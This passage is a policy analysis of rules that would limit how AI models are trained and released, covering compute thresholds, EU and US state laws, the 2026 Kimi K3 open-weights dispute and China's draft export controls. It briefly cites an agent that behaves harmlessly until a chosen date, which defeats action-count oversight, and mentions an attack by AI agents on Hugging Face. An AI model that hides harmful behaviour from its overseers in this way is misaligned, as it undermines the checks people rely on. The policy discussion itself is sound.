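More efficient training methods would also weaken a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, 10²³ operations would achieve in two years what 9 × 10²³ achieve today. Partly for this reason, they would also ban research into more efficient training, which is much more intrusive than any release rule. They acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

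### Counting an agent's actions

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, would regulate agents by how long they act without human involvement, regardless of their training. An agent can gain much of its planning ability while it runs, for instance by searching through many possible plans, and training compute does not measure this. Osogami also rejects a limit on the computation used while running, because models differ greatly in how efficiently they use it, several agents can share the work, and one run can store results for another.

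In its simplest form, the proposed rule lets agents take T consecutive actions if experience shows that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carries very low risk. If experience shows this for sequences of up to 99 actions, regulators could allow 100. Osogami argues that single actions are harmless under normal conditions because developers can identify and exclude the harmful ones, and that short combinations are not much riskier. Nobody can be confident that thousands or millions of actions optimised together are safe.

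The rule has an advantage over limits on training because it applies equally to the original model and to a version that an outsider has retrained. A company that hosts an agent could enforce it by counting the agent's actions and stopping it at the limit. But someone who downloads the weights runs the agent on their own machines, so enforcing the rule there would require monitoring private use instead of private training.

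It also depends on what counts as one action, as does a horizon limit stated in steps. In Osogami's account, an action can be anything from uttering a word to moving a robot arm, and an agent that writes and runs a whole program in one action could do a great deal even when T is small. The record of shorter sequences may also mislead. Osogami warns that an agent could behave harmlessly until a chosen date, in which case 99 safe actions would be little evidence that the hundredth is safe.

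An earlier suggestion would restrict where agents work instead of how long they act. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) raises the possibility of barring systems above some threshold of agency from fields such as energy, finance, health care or the military. Regulators can identify and inspect a hospital or a bank, so this restriction would be easier to enforce than a general limit on actions. It would not cover a retrained agent run outside those fields.

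### When a modified model counts as new in the EU

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and heavier duties on providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations. It does not specify who is responsible after someone other than the original provider fine-tunes a model, according to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick. The European Commission filled this gap with guidelines, under which a company that modifies another's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

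The European Commission uses compute to judge whether a modification is significant. Its *General FAQ* sets the threshold at more than one-third of the original model's training compute and describes crossing it as exceptional. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The draft guidelines had set a much lower threshold, around 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*.

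The reinforcement learning run on gpt-oss-120b, at 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, falls far below all of these.

| Version of the rule | Line for gpt-oss-120b (operations) | Line divided by the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Final guidelines, original compute known | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 80,000 |
| Final guidelines, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 1,600 |
| Draft guidelines | 3 × 10²¹ | 140 |

To reach the first threshold, the outsider would have to generate and train on about 41 trillion tokens, or 4.1 billion attempts of 10,000 tokens each. At an invented price of 20 cents per million tokens, generation alone would cost about $8 million. A trainer with $10 million might become a provider, but one with $1 million would not. Yet in the invented example used for testing, $1 million was enough to take a model from half-hour tasks to four-hour ones.

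A relative threshold also lets an outsider add more compute before the rule applies if the original developer used more, even though a stronger base model probably needs less further training to become dangerous. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) traces this kind of problem to an assumption behind both EU and US rules that capability comes mainly from scaling up pretraining. Under that assumption, companies were easy to track because pretraining on that scale needs scarce chips and energy, but post-training needs much less of both.

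The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that anything the developer later does to the same large pretraining run, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. Z.ai's gains between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a base, would presumably fall under this rule. The developer keeps its existing duties, but switching from short-horizon to long-horizon reward would not by itself create a new model.

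The EU allows developers to release model weights but imposes duties on them. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, but PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* notes that models with systemic risk lose the exemption. Their developers must therefore assess and reduce systemic risks even if they give the weights away. An outsider who modifies a model using more than a third of its original training compute also takes on duties, but only for the modification. No duty depends on what the further training rewards. A small run that turns a limited model into a long-horizon agent does not make the outsider a provider, while a huge run that teaches a model another language could.

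### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further than the EU in holding developers responsible for what others did with their models. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on the developer's duties. A smaller modification would have produced a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer kept some responsibility.

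The bill would have required that developer to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from creating an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have barred release if such a risk remained. The developer's safety protocol would also have had to consider what others could do through post-training. Showing that its own training stayed within a limit would not have been enough to defend a release. The developer would also have had to consider the small retraining runs that EU rules do not regulate, since the example run is more than a million times smaller than the bill's threshold for a new model.

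The bill did not mention reward type or horizon, and its critical harms were mainly mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. Cohen said in the podcast that the bill was not really about loss of control. He expected it to keep only substantially risky open models off the market, but some academics opposed it because they feared losing open models for research. Its thresholds would also have excluded gpt-oss-120b, which was trained with about a twentieth of the required compute.

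### The export rule that exempted published weights

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that controlled the export of model weights. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to develop (*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, 2025). The rule exempted published weights, so a company might have needed a licence to send a model to one foreign customer but not to post it online for everyone.

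The department had decided that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being, a position close to the one NTIA had taken six months earlier. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would bother to divert them. This made the marginal-risk argument part of the rule, and each stronger open release would have raised the baseline and freed more closed models from control. The rule also exempted models that companies built by fine-tuning published weights, provided the additional training stayed below a compute limit.

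The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Even if enforced, the rule would have protected a training limit only as a side effect of keeping some private weights away from foreign trainers. It did not restrict the reward type or training horizon that a licensed foreign recipient could use.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

After the veto, California adopted a lighter law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original run and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an earlier model. The count does not depend on what the training rewards.

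When a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, it must publish a transparency report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. The law does not require a regulator's approval before release. A company could comply while publishing weights that outsiders can easily retrain, as long as it reported its assessments honestly.

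New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. This rule came closer than the other laws to addressing how training on a stronger model's outputs can pass on its abilities, though it would not have covered much cheaper imitation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's system of published frameworks and incident reports.

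The table sets out which parts of the connection between training and release each measure covers.

| Measure | Reward type | Horizon | Release of weights | Fine-tuning by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Exempts pure imitation | Yes, without a figure | Only if weights count as resources | Bans building a capable planner |
| Scher and colleagues | Through the whitelist, above 10²² operations | Through the whitelist, above 10²² operations | Leaves existing weights public | Caps it at 10²³ operations |
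| Osogami | No | Limits actions in use, not training | No | Covers the modified agent in use |
| EU guidelines | No | No | Duties, but no ban | Above a third of the original compute |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No | No | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Original developer partly responsible |
| US export rule (rescinded) | No | No | Exempts published weights | Largely exempt |
| SB 53 | No | No | Reports at release | No |
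| RAISE Act, as first passed | No | No | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Covers costly distillation |

A regulator cannot fill the first two columns without knowing how companies train their models. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments should build the machinery for making and applying rules as well as write the rules. Hadfield, who also worked on the 2024 proposal with Cohen, recommends registering frontier models, and registering and identifying autonomous agents. If each model's entry recorded the rewards and horizons used in training, and each agent's entry named the model behind it, a regulator could notice when a long-horizon agent came from weights that a developer had trained under a limit. The registry would not cover agents whose owners had not registered them, which are the ones the regulator would most need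 to find.

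## Would governments and companies accept such rules?

A release rule works only if a government adopts it and companies obey it. In the summer of 2026, American officials and technology companies argued over the bluntest such rule, a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Most of the large companies defended open weights.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and scheduled the release of its weights for later that month. Within a day, Kimi K3 had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking for front-end coding, the first Chinese model to do so, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that it also came third on the Vals Index, behind two Claude models, and cost much less per token than the leading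 American models.

The Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by imposing sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. An article in Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Some officials were also reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models.

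Twenty-five companies and organisations answered on 24 July with a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so that weekend, and the list eventually passed 230 names.

Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business. On 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement that it had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that barring American businesses from using open models would not stop misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation,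 and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights the same day, one day ahead of schedule, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Any American restriction on Kimi K3 would now come too late to keep the weights private.

The next day, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Simon Willison's weblog. OpenAI's leaders thus supported both letters. The two are compatible, even if they appear opposed, because a company can want open weights to stay legal and also want the most capable systems to advance more slowly.

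OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took roughly that position when reporters questioned him in Congress. According to a reporter's notes in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, he called open source an important part of the ecosystem, said he was open to mandatory testing before deployment if the government chose the right version, and thought independent federal auditing made a lot of sense. In September, he agreed within hours to Amodei's call for outside evaluators inside AI companies.

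The industry campaign may have won more than it asked for. In August, the US government was setting up a voluntary safety review of AI models, but it apparently left out open-weight models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes this partly to lobbying by Nvidia and others. MacCarthy agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt a model from testing just because its developer plans to give it away.

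### Arguments and interests

The letter's best argument is that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses first, and many teams working openly will find more of them. The signatories add that a few closed models would be single points of failure, which can break or leak in ways outsiders cannot see.

They also concede that developers cannot control weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. A limit on training objectives has this weakness, and finding software flaws does not fix it.

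Amodei's strongest reply is that a capable model might soon help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years even in the best case. He does not consider this settled and wants open models tested to see whether they add risk.

Most of the participants also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, Dell sells servers, and Hugging Face distributes open weights. Start-ups among the signatories can build products on free models instead of paying frontier prices. Anthropic charges premium prices for models that customers cannot download, which cheap substitutes threaten. Bessent's warning that "open source is not open season on American IP" was also partly commercial, since it concerned Chinese companies copying what American ones had paid to develop.

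Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* disputes this. It argues that free models pose little threat if customers keep paying for frontier ability, and that if customers switch, frontier models were not worth the premium (an argument also published in Truth on the Market, 2026).

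Gold (2026) proposes in *An open letter to Dario* to slow the AI race by requiring openness. A company that offered a model to the public would have to publish its weights, while internal research models would be exempt. Such a law might reduce the money available for the race, but it would also let outsiders retrain every commercial model with any reward and horizon. Anyone who wants to preserve training limits would therefore have to oppose it.

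### Amodei's November plan and the midterm elections

Amodei's two autumn essays moved the argument from open weights to how companies develop models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed evaluators with employee-like access, common standards among companies in democracies, and coordination with China. He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face showed what a more capable swarm might do.

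In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) explains that government could block an internal training run as well as a release. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. If a model crossed a threshold, its developer would need matching safety and security measures before continuing.

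The reported plan does not restrict reward type or training horizon. But an agency that can stop a training run could, in principle, object to how a company rewards its model. The evaluators would examine training processes as well as finished models, so they could check how the company calculated the reward.

When a developer planned to publish a model's weights or open it to fine-tuning, the agency would need to apply its threshold to what the model could do after further training. Otherwise, the plan would still let others train the model past the limits after release.

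OpenAI published its own proposal hours after Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with companies raising the limits only after proving that their safeguards work. Parekh points out that they named no enforcer and no waiting period. A company can therefore support the proposal without agreeing to let a regulator stop its next model.

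The midterm elections made federal legislation more likely. Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive bill. President Trump would still have to sign it. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed, while the administration has tried to curtail state laws. A state such as California could act first, but it would have even less power over foreign developers than the federal government.

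Neither the election nor the essays settled what to do about open weights. Congress could require tests for closed models and exempt open ones, as the voluntary review apparently did. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who led the July letter, was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Nvidia has more reason to fight a cap on computing power or a ban on open models than capability thresholds, which would not directly reduce demand for its chips.

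### What a government can reach after publication

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the country. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). They stayed offline for nearly three weeks (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*). A similar order could not have taken Kimi K3 offline once people had downloaded it.

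Two days before that order, Amodei wrote that regulators should be able to have an unsafe release "blocked or reversed", as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. An open-weight release can't be reversed, so regulators would have to decide before publication whether to block it.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. After a model's weights are published, MacCarthy identifies two chokepoints, the sites that distribute the weights, such as Hugging Face, and the cloud companies that rent out machines to run them. The second is important because the best models are so large. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would take up 5.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 70 Nvidia H100 chips. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, they would still need about 18 chips. Retraining takes considerably more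 memory, so most people who want to retrain such a model have to rent machines.

A ban would therefore have to do at least four things:

- Order hosting sites to remove the weights, including compressed and fine-tuned copies.
- Make cloud companies check which models their customers run and train.
- Penalise companies that use or retrain the model.
- Persuade other countries to do the same.

The second would be the most intrusive. Fine-tuning and compression both change the numbers in a weights file, so a cloud company could not rely on comparing files with a list of banned ones. It would have to examine the model's structure or behaviour, and customers who run confidential work in the cloud would object. A trainer could also distil the banned model into a smaller one with a different structure, which would be even harder to recognise.

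Critics reply that criminals would download the weights from somewhere else. MacCarthy answers that bans on guns and pirated films also fail to stop everyone, and that a model available only illegally is unattractive to ordinary companies. His answer is not very reassuring about biological weapons, since a single determined group is enough to cause a disaster.

The case for a ban is much better when the ban protects a training-objective limit, because the companies most likely to undo such a limit are respectable ones that also obey bans. Amodei's objection that attackers are rarely legitimate businesses is therefore weaker here than against a ban aimed at misuse. A ban based on a model's country of origin would still make little sense, because an American company could retrain an American open model to plan as easily as a foreign one.

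The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* objects more generally that restricting one provider may determine who can easily use a capability without controlling the capability itself. Whether that is true depends on how many other sources of the capability exist. When one company is far ahead, withholding its weights keeps the capability scarce, but this becomes less effective as others catch up.

In the United States, developers would probably also challenge a rule on withholding weights on free-speech grounds, since courts are wary of laws that require permission before publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. A rule on how a company trains its models, which regulates conduct inside the company, is probably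 easier to defend, as is a condition on a hosted service.

Foreign developers remain the hardest problem. MacCarthy would require both open and closed models to comply with American safety rules as a condition of sale in the American market. That gives a Chinese company with paying American customers a reason to cooperate, but a company that only gives weights away has less to lose.

### How China balances openness and control

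The Chinese government can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights whenever it chooses. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, but he does not read this as a permanent commitment to openness. The day after Kimi K3's launch, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech, then called for "security and controllability" and better measures against loss of control.

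Releasing open models has served China well so far. The models bring Chinese companies attention, investors and staff, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. American export controls leave these companies short of chips, so they struggle to serve users while training their next models. It helps somewhat when users run the weights on their own machines. Cheap open models also undercut American rivals' high prices.

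Webster thinks a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests could change Beijing's mind. According to him, a joint American and British analysis rated the hacking ability of recent top Chinese models as significantly behind, which may be why Beijing hasn't changed its mind yet. He doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models, because people in China pass several identity checks to get online and the best models can need millions of dollars of hardware.

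Chinese officials had been discussing restrictions before Kimi K3. In early July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* lists a milder option, simple registration for basic tools.

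On 16 October, China published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that China could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 is above that size. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would not affect access through a programming interface, website or app, and it offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. Public consultation closed on 15 November.

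If the final rules require a licence before a company publishes advanced weights, China will have the legal checkpoint that a release rule needs, although the draft uses it for different purposes. One of the draft's criteria is parameter count, which does not change when somebody trains a model with a new reward. GLM-5.3, at 753 billion parameters, would be well below that threshold despite its hacking ability, but the criterion on world-leading capabilities might still cover its successor. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that the draft would restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities, but GLM-5.3 is already public.

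The draft suggests that Beijing will impose limits when they suit its own interests, which makes agreement between the United States and China easier to imagine. American opponents of regulation often argue that any limit at home will let China win because China will not limit itself, but a Lawfare article had called this a fallacy even before the draft. In September, the two governments also set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, and mentions preventing biological weapons as one area where China has reason to cooperate.

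A shared rule on reward and horizon would be harder to negotiate. Each government can test a published model without the other's permission, but neither can see how the other's companies train their models. Long-horizon agents also have obvious military and economic uses, so each side would suspect the other of keeping them for itself.

### Countries that want to run their own models

A ban on powerful open weights would meet resistance well beyond Silicon Valley and Beijing. An article in Just Security points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, and that closed models are too expensive for many of them to depend on. They want to adapt an open model to their own languages and laws. If American companies stopped publishing weights, the article argues, these users would turn to Chinese models and China's progress would continue.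 Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a similar case against rules that penalise open models.

The June order gave foreign customers another reason to want their own copies. A European hospital that relied on Fable 5 lost access for weeks because of a decision in Washington. It could have kept using an open model that it ran itself. Foreign governments may well accept that some models are too dangerous to publish and still refuse to depend on a service that another country can switch off.

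Chinese weights are not a fully secure alternative either. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes anxiety among foreign start-ups and research institutions after the October draft, which showed that Beijing can stop the supply. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published the same month, treats the draft as a possible shift in China's long-standing support for open weights and considers the consequences for "AI sovereignty", a country's control over the AI it relies on. Existing copies will keep working, but a country that has built its public services on Chinese models may be unable to download the next one.

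Some of this demand is compatible with a release rule. Weights below the threshold would be enough for a ministry that wants to translate documents or answer questions about benefits. For stronger models, several countries could jointly host a copy in a secure facility, with a guarantee that no single government could cut the others off. The facility would control retraining, much like the sandbox that Özcan and colleagues propose. Participants would have to trust the facility's operator, and the original developer would have to trust all of them not to leak the weights.

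A government that wants its own long-horizon agents would still object. If it had to accept a limited model while American and Chinese companies kept unlimited ones for internal use, the rule would look like an attempt to preserve those companies' lead. The rule would be easier to defend abroad if the limit also applied to the models those companies train for themselves.

### What a developer would give up

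In August 2026, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026). At that rate, the $1.11 million three-run test in the earlier example would cost about nine minutes of revenue, and a hundred such tests would cost less than a day's.

Long-horizon training is another matter, because it produces the agents that customers pay for. The loss can be estimated as

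L = V × s × f,

where V is annual revenue, s the share that comes from long tasks, and f the fraction of that business the developer loses. Anthropic does not publish s, so suppose it is half.

Prices give a rough guide to f. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $46 with the open GLM-5.2. If a limited Claude model were no better than the open one, and Anthropic had to match the lower price to keep its customers, it would earn 46% less on the same work. The real loss could be larger, since some customers would leave altogether, or smaller if customers valued Claude for other reasons.

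If every competitor accepted the same limit, customers could not find a better agent elsewhere, but some would decide that the weaker agents were not worth buying. The assumed loss in the table is 15% of the business.

| | Only Anthropic accepts the limit | Every competitor accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue, V | $65 billion | $65 billion |
| Share from long tasks, s (assumed) | 50% | 50% |
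| Fraction lost, f | 46% | 15% (assumed) |
| Annual loss, L | $15 billion | $4.9 billion |

Only the first row comes from reported revenue, so the totals indicate only the rough scale. They also leave out the money a developer would save on training chips by doing less reinforcement learning. Lost growth could matter more to investors than lost sales. Anthropic expected to tell them that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion a year (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). A market of that size presumably depends on AI doing long, complex jobs.

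Closed developers would lose nothing under a rule to keep weights private, because they already do so. Moonshot and Z.ai, which release their weights, would mostly lose adoption. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had about 410,000 downloads in a month. If one download in a thousand led to a customer who spent $50,000 a year on hosted services or support, that month's downloads would bring in about $20 million a year. The conversion rate and spending are invented, and one person can download a model many times. The companies would also lose attention that helps them attract staff and investment, which is harder to value but may be worth more.

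The cost of restricting fine-tuning depends on the company's business. OpenAI is voluntarily closing its fine-tuning service, which suggests that it no longer expects much from the service. Thinking Machines sells Tinker largely on the freedom it gives customers, so a rule that required every grader to run on the host's servers would cost Thinking Machines far more than OpenAI.

### One company or all of them

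Suppose three companies sell agents that can handle tasks of 20, 16 and 12 hours, and a training limit would halve each figure. If only the leader accepts the limit, its agent drops to 10 hours and falls to third place. If all three accept it, their agents handle 10, 8 and 6 hours, and the order is unchanged.

Amodei reasons similarly when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without their having to sacrifice commercial advantage. He adds that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts such agreements between rivals.

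The order would not always stay the same, because a company whose strength lies in reinforcement learning would lose more than one with an excellent base model. Customers could also switch to existing open-weight models. If people could already download an agent that handled 11-hour tasks, it would beat all three limited products. A limit on every company would therefore preserve their revenue only if it was set above the level of what is already public and nobody published anything much better afterwards. Companies that accepted a training limit would have a strong commercial reason to support a rule on weights as well.

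A company that acts alone may also have to give up revenue or part of its lead, which Amodei writes that Anthropic has done repeatedly for the sake of its mission. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company disclosed a training delay in November. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Yet earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Companies seem willing to accept delays of some weeks voluntarily, but no leading company has offered to abandon a whole method of training, which is a far larger sacrifice.

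### Why closed developers might gain

A rule that kept powerful weights private would favor closed developers by removing free competitors and leaving customers with the hosted services that closed developers sell. Amodei acknowledges that banning Chinese open models would protect American companies from competition but says this was never his goal. Karpf objects to letting the company that is winning the race help write the rules, even if the company's chief executive is sincere.

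Some evidence supports Amodei. He opposed the ban when supporting it would have helped his company, and he wants the tests to apply to closed models too. OpenAI and Google also signed the letter in favour of open weights, although they sell closed models. But mandatory tests with a high fixed cost can favour large companies even if nobody intends it. In his statement, Amodei supports exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and academia, which would reduce this advantage.

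Limits on training objectives would instead weaken the long-horizon agents that closed developers depend on, while Nvidia could keep selling chips and start-ups could keep adapting existing open models. A law that combined both kinds of rule would burden both camps, so it would be harder to dismiss as protection for Anthropic, but both camps would have a reason to oppose it.

### Comparing the parts

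| Rule | Support so far | Who would lose most | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Amodei; Altman, with conditions | Small developers near the threshold | Including retraining in the test |
| Delayed weights | Several companies already delay | Open developers, if the delay is long | Allowing the delay to end in refusal |
| Limits on hosted fine-tuning | Some hosts already impose them | Hosts such as Tinker | Customers can move abroad |
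| Limits on reward and horizon | No leading company | Developers of the best agents | Inspecting private training everywhere |

Mandatory testing has the best prospects. It would cost frontier companies little, and even the July letter is favorable toward rigorous evaluation and protections tied to demonstrated harms. The government is less well prepared. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the duties in OpenAI's June 2026 proposal must be carried out in sequence and depend on prerequisites the proposal does not state. Severe-risk evaluations were among the proposal's most important requirements, but an agency cannot require a test that it does not know how to run or whose results it cannot compare between companies. The tests under discussion cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment, and a developer could pass them all without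 ever training its model further to plan over long horizons.

Short delays are nearly as easy to accept. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, and Z.ai planned two weeks for GLM-5.3. A developer can profit from a short delay, because nobody else can host the model in the meantime. A six-month delay would be much more expensive, since better models would appear before the weights came out.

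A longer delay would give defenders more time. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that closed models lead open ones by about six months. A mandatory three-month delay would extend that lead to nine months if open developers could not shorten it in other ways. Companies and their allies would resist much harder if a regulator could use the delay to block a release permanently.

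A government can easily enforce limits on hosted fine-tuning against a company within its reach, as the June order showed for hosted models. These limits would also affect fewer users than a ban on weights. But customers could rent a less restricted service elsewhere. China's draft export controls don't cover access through programming interfaces, so a Chinese fine-tuning service might be free to accept these customers. Customers could also download an open model and train it on rented machines. To prevent this, a government would have to cover cloud companies as well, which brings back the problem of inspecting private work.

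Governments and companies are least likely to accept limits on reward and horizon. These limits would affect the most profitable part of AI companies' business, and their main benefit is avoiding an accident that has not happened on a large scale. Governments might go further after another serious incident involving long-horizon agents, and the evaluators now starting work inside companies could at least tell them how those agents were trained. So far, companies have offered at most to wait before training or using a stronger model.
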